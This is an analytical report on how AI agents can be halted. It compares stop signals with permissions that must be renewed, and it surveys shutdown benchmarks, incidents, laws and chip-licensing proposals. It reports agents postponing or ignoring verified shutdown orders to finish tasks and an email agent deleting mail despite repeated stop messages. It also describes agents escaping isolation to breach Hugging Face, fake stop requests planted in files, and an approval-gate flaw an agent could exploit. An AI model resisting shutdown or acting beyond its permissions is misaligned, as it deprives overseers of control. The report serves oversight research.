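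Automatic renewal still makes a stop easier to deliver, because the authority can refuse a renewal by doing nothing. It doesn't have to get a message to every browser, as it does when revoking a certificate, though someone still has to notice that something is wrong.

A design can keep some human judgment by using two time limits. A program could issue permissions that last ten minutes, but only on days that a person had authorized after reviewing the agent's work. In a 30-day month, the program would issue 4,320 permissions and the person would make 30 decisions. The agent would lose access within about ten minutes if the network failed, and within about a day if the person fell ill.

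The person could still authorize each day out of habit. Thirty reviews a month leave more time for each than 720 hourly confirmations would, but a problem that only a person would recognize could continue for most of a day. Shortening that delay requires asking people more often or relying on a monitoring program to determine when to call them.

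## AI agents in tests, incidents and daily use

The simplest way to stop an AI agent is to tell it to stop, in the same stream of text that gave it the task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They inserted a stop request partway through recordings of agents doing programming work and had seven recent models respond. The requests ranged from a plain order to a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must terminate. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding software to check whether the request carried the operator's signature. They tested each model 9,000 times.

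On average, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, called Terminal-Bench, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time in each of the three settings.

Some agents kept going even after verifying that the request was genuine. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed the signature. One model, Kimi K3, checked a shutdown order, found it valid and postponed it because its work was complete but not yet submitted. When told that its budget was nearly gone and it must stop, the same model chose to apply its fix quickly before stopping. A model's stated reason may not be the actual cause of its behavior, but these examples fit the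 theory that an unfinished task is reason enough for an agent to keep running.

Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller version of the test with no signatures, so the agent had no way to tell who had sent the request. They then planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
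|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, a trusting model sometimes stops when it shouldn't, and a suspicious one sometimes ignores a real stop signal. The signature check reduced missed stops for every model here except DeepSeek, and cut Fable 5's rate from 23% to zero. This is a good reason to sign stop signals as well as confirmations, at least when the agent itself decides whether to obey.

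These tests measure whether an agent obeys a request it has already received. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to send one. They also cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### A stranger's order

The agent described earlier, which shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name, was part of a two-week trial at Northeastern University and elsewhere. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts, a chat server and nearly unrestricted use of a virtual computer. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, files and scheduled tasks.

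A single case can't show how often agents are deceived this way, and Shapira and colleagues also describe manipulation attempts that failed. But the agent also gave up its files and privileges, so a forged stop signal can do more damage than just halting the agent. It is safer to let many people use a signal that can only stop the system than one that an agent interprets.

### Why a benchmark of ordinary scenarios gives 16%

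*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on more than a thousand workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful. In one, an agent summarizes patient records for an overwhelmed hospital and has a tool that could send them to an outside service for faster processing. A second model judged whether the agent had done something risky. It found risky behavior 15.8% of the time in scenarios built around resisting shutdown or restrictions, compared with 20.9% across all scenarios.

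The 15.8% measures how often agents did something harmful, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, when Chen and colleagues gave them a motive and an opportunity. An agent could add to that figure without being told to stop, so it is not the share of shutdowns that agents blocked. It is higher than most of the rates that Biyani and colleagues found with signatures, but the results aren't directly comparable because Biyani and colleagues interrupted routine programming and counted only failures to stop.

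Misbehavior also depends on how much pressure a scenario applies. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of 35 scenarios, recorded almost no misbehavior when a scenario contained neither a threat to the agent nor an opportunity to act on it. When both were present, Grok 4.20 misbehaved 36% of the time on average. Threats to the agent's survival or goals tended to produce more misbehavior than other threats, whereas Chen and colleagues found less misbehavior than average in their shutdown scenarios. The results may differ because of the models chosen or how the scenarios were written. None of these percentages estimates how often an agent in an ordinary office would resist its overseer.

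### Approval gates and stop commands that leak

No published experiment seems to have compared how often the two designs fail to stop the same agents. The closest is a test of the software that is supposed to stop them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks, the programs that turn a language model's text into actions, and found that none of them fully enforced its own stop controls.

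Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, which is stop-unless-confirmed for a single action. In all five, holding one action did not hold the others that the agent had planned for the same step. Suppose an agent plans to close a customer's account, which needs approval, and in the same step to email the customer that the account has closed. The software holds the closure but sends the email without waiting, so the customer gets the email even if the person refuses the closure.

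Stop-on-signal designs also failed to stop some actions. When an operator cancelled a run, an action already under way could still take effect after the software had reported the cancellation. Similarly, some actions finished after the software had reported that their time limit was up. One framework avoided the time-limit problem by allowing limits only on tools it could interrupt.

Khan tested the frameworks with small scripted programs, so no agent was trying to get around anything. With real models giving the instructions, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. This happened every time a model planned an action held for approval side by side with another action, which models did not always do. In more natural customer-service tasks, they made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. An agent trying to act without approval could exploit the flaw by planning two actions at once, without forging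 anything.

Khan's fix is a separate program that every outside action must pass through. It holds all of a run's actions while a decision is pending and blocks them after a refusal or cancellation. In tests, it closed the leaks in all six frameworks and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. The protection fails if the agent has any way to act on the outside world without going through the program.

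### The email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. According to Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more. Compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

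Yue was away from the computer and messaging the agent from a phone. According to Willison's description of the screenshots, Yue asked at 6:00 what the agent was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, the last time in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands to delete old mail, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost, though an AI system wrote that summary. The details come from Yue's own account, and the screenshots can't show whether the model read the messages and kept going or the messages were waiting in a queue.

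Yue had tried both designs. The instruction "Don't act until I tell you" was an attempt at stop-unless-confirmed, and the later messages were stop signals. Both depended on the model reading text and acting on it, and they failed within minutes of each other. Yue was able to stop the agent by going to the computer because that didn't depend on the model.

The lost instruction is the more revealing failure. In an enforced stop-unless-confirmed design, a lost message halts the system. Here the lost message was the rule that required permission, so the agent ran freely until someone stopped it. If a rule to ask first exists only in text the model reads, the system becomes stop-on-signal whenever the model loses or disregards that rule.

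An enforced version would have given the agent an account that could read mail but not delete it, with a separate program to carry out each deletion after Yue approved it. If the agent then failed to wait, it would only have produced deletion requests, and no mail would have been deleted without her approval.

Other evidence also suggests that written rules are a weak safeguard. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw agents can edit the files that hold their operating instructions. OpenClaw has what it calls heartbeats, which wake the agent every half hour to check whether anything needs doing. Unlike Deochake's heartbeats, they do not act as permission to continue. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behavior, the share of GPT-4.1's runs with a risky action fell only from 20% to 17%. The instruction prevented some risky actions, but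 new ones appeared in runs that had been safe without it.

### What stopped AI systems that did harm

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop questions for classifying incidents and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them separately for the other 1,400. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

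In 972 of these incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Among the 241 incidents with a stop, the stop came from a company's own decision in 76, a government order in 58, a court in 41, a platform or cloud provider in 34, and an automatic cutoff inside the system in 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. Perez includes unused legal powers among the available stops. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, though, technology was missing in 30 of 35.

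That last result matters most for AI agents, but few of those 30 systems resemble Yue's email assistant. Fifteen were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Perez classed the system as resisting a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

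Like the railway inquiries, the database can miss successful halts, because news outlets may never report a halt that prevents all harm. The 80% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a dangerous AI system will keep running. The categories also don't record whether a system needed permission to continue, so they can't show which design works better.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance, then rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The share of legal gaps is large partly because the coding counts deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. A coder who thought the main obstacle was detecting fakes would classify many of those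 cases as technical gaps.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some escaped to the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

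The overseer therefore played no part in the stop. OpenAI could not signal its agents to stop an attack it didn't know they were carrying out. Requiring the agents to renew their permission would have helped only if someone had to check what they were doing before each renewal.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI changed its monitoring after the breach. It had previously concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for training and evaluation runs that involve tools and its more capable models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators.

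If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This is the alarm-and-countdown form of stop-unless-confirmed, in which the teams must confirm that nothing is wrong. Because they are expected to pause if they are still unsure, an agent can't avoid a pause merely by confusing them.

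But people still have to pause the run, and OpenAI's wording does not describe a timer that halts it if the teams fail to act. The conductor at Hinton had a similar duty and did not apply the brake. A researcher with an expensive training run at stake may likewise be tempted to wait a few more minutes. An automatic pause at the end of the half hour would remove that temptation but cause more false stops.

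The 30 minutes is only part of the delay. OpenAI has a separate target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. If both steps take the full time, an agent could run for an hour after the first sign of trouble, and longer if the detectors miss the early signs. At the rate Deochake measured after killing the orchestrator, five agents could make more than 14,000 tool calls in an hour.

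A stop-on-signal design works only if the alarm sounds. Chen and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4, a commercially developed safety filter, over 400 records of an agent's work, and it correctly flagged only one of the 80 that contained risky actions. OpenAI's monitors have access to much more information, including the model's internal activity, and use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. OpenAI has not published how often they miss something. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a customer guide to a related service, warns that the service can overlook problems and flag legitimate work, and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions.

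### How often people approve

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's early account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking commands, because most commands are harmless. For better evidence, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the decline may be due to differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner,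 but it matches what researchers found with train drivers and vigilance devices.

In the earlier probability model, this would make the chance of a missed stop about 0.86 under stop-unless-confirmed, compared with 0.60 for stop-on-signal in the invented example. But the 0.60 assumes that an overseer overlooks only one danger in five unprompted. If the agent blocks half of all stop signals, as in that example, stop-unless-confirmed is still better when overseers would overlook more than about 73% of dangers unprompted. Testers who approved a dangerous command when asked about it would probably also have missed it unprompted.

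The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they were working in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. And Anthropic was arguing for a product, an automated mode in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

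This mode is still stop-unless-confirmed for the actions it reviews, but a program confirms them. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person. If no person is available, the software ends the session.

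In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In those it let through, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users had already bypassed the prompts. By June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Like a worn-out brake shoe placed on a dead-man pedal, these settings let the system keep running without a person's confirmation, but the manufacturer provides them as part of the product.

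### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from stop-unless-confirmed towards stop-on-signal oversight. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. That share rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Over the same span, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%.

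The rise in interruptions is the best evidence that this is sound judgement, because people who had stopped watching would probably interrupt less. Anthropic's later figures also show that people will push back when a question deserves thought. They reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A programmer who reviews the plan, lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may be focusing on the points where attention is most useful.

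A higher interruption rate need not mean closer supervision, because someone who approves nothing in advance has more left to interrupt. People may also interrupt because the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a clumsy method, which is weak evidence that they would catch it deleting a database. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start, while cautious people gave up. The Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that part of the change may come from users adjusting default settings that never suited them.

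Both explanations are probably right, but for different decisions. People approve 97% of the prompts, and the experiment with testers suggests that many weren't reading them. Those users lose little protection by turning the prompts off. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable substitute when the agent changes files and a programmer can undo the changes. It is a poor substitute when the agent sends an email or wipes a disk, because the action may be over before anyone can react, and it doesn't work at all when the user is away. A user who turns off every prompt also loses the ones that would have been useful in these cases.

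Anthropic could test how well interruption works by repeating its experiment with automatic approval switched on. Testers would see a dangerous command appear in the agent's activity stream, with no prompt to answer, and Anthropic would count how many stopped the agent before the command finished.

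## Laws and chip designs for halting AI systems

Almost all laws that require a way to stop AI systems use stop-on-signal designs. Stop-unless-confirmed designs appear mainly in proposals for AI chips that would work only with a current licence.

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. California's act instead makes a provider revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels on the system's output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

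### Stop buttons and shutdown orders

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and those built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules for the listed uses will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for regulated products.

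The supplier must build in a way to stop the system, and the organization using it must assign someone to oversee it. Perez notes that no public authority may press the stop button and that the Act never defines a safe state. The organization must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But it monitors the system by following the supplier's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent way to discover risks.

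A stop-unless-confirmed design might count as a "similar procedure" if the overseer could halt the system quickly by withholding confirmation. A long confirmation interval would make it a poor substitute for a stop button. The Act does not require a stop-unless-confirmed design.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown when harm to people's lives or bodies is imminent. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that a company has no means of carrying out.

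Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also require a suspension.

None of the binding provisions that Perez describes requires anyone to renew an AI system's permission to run. An EU rule outside the survey does work this way, but for machinery. It requires remote-controlled machines to stop if they receive no validation signal. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, came closer to requiring this for AI systems. If a user of a companion chatbot credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the exchange. This is the alarm form of stop-unless-confirmed, without a countdown.

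Perez proposes that emergency stop orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. This would protect companies from orders that are no longer justified. But if the agency missed the deadline while the danger remained, the system could restart. Perez would also have each order state the conditions for resuming, which would reduce this risk if the system had to meet them before restarting.

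### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

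The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behavior by the system that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
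- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An agent that blocks a stop signal would therefore give the government grounds to send another. A new order helps only if somebody notices the interference and the company can still carry the order out. The bill also gives a company 15 days to report an incident, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows its staff to rule out a false alarm.

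A company under an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, or petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

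The bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet, but OpenAI still had not released the model.

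In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How a licensed chip would work

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, proposed an "operating license" for the specialized chips in AI data centers. A security module on each chip would let it run only with a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. The most immediate purpose was to enforce export controls, since the issuer could stop renewing the key for a smuggled chip.

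Petrie would spread the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, so that an attacker could not defeat it in one place. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random number, which the chip sends to the licence issuer, probably through its owner.
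2. If the issuer decides that the chip may run, it signs each number and returns the signatures as licences.
3. Each block checks its licence against its own number. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, and each operation uses up one unit.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as routing data, and the chip's computations come out wrong.

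The allowance is measured in work rather than time, so a licence that covers one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of that speed. An agent that expected the issuer to refuse its next licence could run for longer by working slowly. A time limit would prevent this, but it would need a tamper-proof clock.

The number of licences also limits how closely people could supervise them. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day. That would mean signing two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Programs would have to issue the licences, as they already issue short-lived website certificates, while people decided which data centers or companies should keep receiving them.

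Some of the parts already exist, but no AI chip has the complete system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty ways of controlling AI through hardware and cloud services by how close they are to use:

| Part of a licensing system | State of development |
|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer's access | In wide use |
| A chip checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature | Available on Nvidia's H100 |
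| A manufacturer unlocks a chip's features with a licence | Intel has sold this commercially |
| An AI chip halts without a current licence and resists determined attackers | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Several governments must sign before a large training run can start | Speculative; no prototype |

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If work began now, licensed chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

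A cloud company could start much sooner by requiring customers to renew permission for each AI system they run. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares licences for individual deployments to the access controls that cloud companies already have. Software could enforce these licences without new chips, but only for customers of participating companies.

### Tampering and stolen keys

Someone who has a chip in a laboratory can attack it in ways that an agent on a server cannot. A brief voltage change might make a block skip its check, and a focused beam of ions can rewire a circuit. Petrie's design relies on having many blocks on each chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who took months to unlock one chip would gain little.

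Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against such attacks, including attempts to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use. Petrie's main design avoids part of this problem by storing no secret on the chip, but it would still need to resist attacks that disrupt the check.

Ansari agrees that even governments could not easily modify thousands of chips one at a time. A government might do better to insert a flaw during manufacture, which would affect every chip in the production run. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips to look for such changes. Ansari argues that against a government, tampering only needs to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. That would be enough to check compliance with a treaty, but it would not stop a dangerous system already running on the modified chips.

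An AI agent would need human help to rewire a chip, but it could try to write software that uses only the parts no block controls. Petrie therefore proposes that auditors confirm that several blocks control every path through the chip.

Petrie would keep the signing key in dedicated secure hardware. Requiring several parties to sign would also protect against theft, but it creates more ways for a licence to lapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five signers. Each has an independent 5% chance of losing its key to a thief and an independent 5% chance of failing to respond:

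| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that too few signers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring a majority protects well against both failures. The real risks would be higher if all five signers used the same software, because one flaw could expose every key. Shared signing also gives little protection against deception if all the signers rely on the same misleading report. Ansari adds that nobody has settled who would choose the signers or what should happen when one does not respond.

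### Chips already sold

A manufacturer cannot add Petrie's blocks to a finished chip. For chips already planned for export, CNAS suggested an early form of the licence in firmware, the software built into the chip. That would be quicker but easier to defeat, and owners who wanted to avoid the licence might refuse the update.

The older chips' share of total computing power would shrink over time. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, the older ones would provide about 4% of the total after four years. But they would still work, and Ansari notes that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Chip licences could therefore be much better at limiting the largest future projects than at stopping a capable model already copied onto unlicensed chips.

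### Outages and staged slowdowns

A failure at the licence issuer could halt hospitals, banks and other services that depend on AI. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup. A dangerous system could then also run for days on its last licence, so a data center would still need an ordinary stop button.

Long licences would not help after a power cut, because each block's allowance resets to zero when the chip restarts. If a storm knocked out both the power and the network, the chips would stay unusable after the power returned until someone restored contact with the issuer. Hospitals would need another way to work in the meantime.

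A gradual halt could do less damage than a sudden one. RAND, an American research organization, has described chips that fall to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expires. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and to consider slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version before shutting it down. These are sensible ways to halt a service that may be faulty, for much the same reason that chemical plants shut down in stages.

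Slowing a system is less useful against an agent that is actively doing harm. At 1% performance, 100,000 chips could still do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed, which may be enough to attack other computers. The slower setting would also need to cut the agent's access to outside services. In August 2026 OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, a model it was developing. Because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated environments with restricted network access, where development continued.

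Rehearsing a halt would show, before an emergency, whether the stop button works, which services fail, and whether their backups work. A company could switch off a model in one region for an hour, or let the licences expire on a small batch of chips. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model but not to practice doing so.

### The power of the licence issuer

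An issuer that can halt a dangerous AI system by refusing to renew its licence can also halt systems run by a competitor, a political opponent or a foreign country. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the engineering ones. A few countries dominate advanced chip production, and the United States would have the most influence over licences. Countries that import chips have good reason to resist a system that lets another government turn off their data centers. Large AI companies might also use their influence over a regulator to keep out rivals.

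Even without such a system, a US government order has already led a company to withdraw AI models. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. It restored full access on July 1, after training a filter to block the method.

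The order was at least a definite act that Anthropic could dispute in public. With licensed chips, an issuer could get the same result by not answering a request, and then blame a technical fault or a backlog. A law could make this harder by requiring the issuer to give written reasons for every refusal and giving the chip's owner a quick appeal. The chip could run at reduced speed while a court considered the case, unless the issuer showed that this was dangerous.

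CNAS argues that licences need not involve secret monitoring or insecure back doors. That addresses the worry about spying, but whoever issues licences could still refuse to grant one. Requiring licences in fewer cases would limit that power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests them for less trusted users, or for a future in which the risks of AI development warrant them. Most chip owners would then not need a licence, but somebody would still have to decide which users to trust.

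Perez thinks licensed chips partly make up for laws that let companies judge for themselves when a system has become too dangerous. Perez argues that how well the chips work depends on who decides whether to renew a licence and what evidence that person sees.

### Halting an agent, a model or an industry

A false stop usually does the least harm when it affects a single agent. The operator can often cut off the agent's access to tools and restart it later from a saved copy. Perez identifies at least six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Intervening at only one of these may let activity continue at another.

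Chip licences are a crude way to stop one agent, because the same chips may be running the model for thousands of other customers. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular models or tasks. Until then, giving the agent short-lived permissions for its own accounts and tools, and letting them expire to stop it, would affect far fewer people.

Halting a company's model costs much more. A model that just met the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day. A needless halt as long as Fable's 19-day withdrawal would therefore cost the company about $26 million in revenue, not counting its customers' losses. In the earlier invented example, stop-unless-confirmed was worthwhile if one missed stop cost more than about 16 false stops. If false stops were as frequent as in that example but cost $26 million each, a missed stop would have to cost more than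 $400 million for the design to be worthwhile.

A widely used model could cause such a loss if it began attacking computer networks. But the calculation is a strong reason to make false stops much rarer for a whole model than for one agent, by using longer licences, several signers and backup channels.

Halting every company at once would also leave customers with no competitor's model to switch to, so it would make sense only for a danger that many companies shared. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory finding that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can create biological weapons. Stopping that laboratory alone would leave its competitors using the same method.

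### An international off switch

Any country that stops developing AI while others continue may fall behind, so countries have a reason to keep going even if they all fear the result. A shared off switch could remove that reason if each country could verify that the others had stopped. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development.

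Voluntary cooperation can help, but it has limits. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading through computers around the world in 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A company with billions of dollars at stake in its model might well refuse to cooperate.

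*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists questions that the designers of an international switch would have to answer, including which institution would run it, which AI abilities would justify using it, and how far AI could spread before a switch became unworkable. Barnett and Scher also ask how to protect it from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut off other AI systems. A single global switch would be an especially attractive target because whoever captured it could stop every rival at once.

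Requiring several governments to agree is the obvious safeguard, but its effect depends on whether AI systems need a signal to stop or a licence to keep running. Suppose twenty governments share control. If a stop signal needs all twenty signatures, any one government can keep the world's AI running by refusing to sign. If the licence needs all twenty, any one government can halt the world's AI by refusing, and could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. A majority rule prevents one government from deciding alone, but it lets eleven governments shut down the data centers of the other nine.

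The threat of a shutdown could also weaken the switch over time. Ansari describes a model in which overly strict export controls push a rival country to develop its own chips faster. Licences might have the same effect, and a country that made its own chips could leave out the security blocks. Companies are also increasingly able to train models across many ordinary internet connections, which makes the training harder for inspectors to find.

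A less centralized system would let each government license the chips in its own territory under conditions all the governments had agreed to. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a processor on each AI chip that could generate verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Foreign inspectors could then check compliance without being able to turn anything off. In a 2024 article on the CNAS website, Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report, compares such checks to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests.

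This arrangement is more likely to win governments' consent, and no single theft or dispute could halt the world's AI. However, a government determined to keep its AI running could continue signing its own licences. The other governments would find out, but they would have to stop it by diplomacy, sanctions or force.
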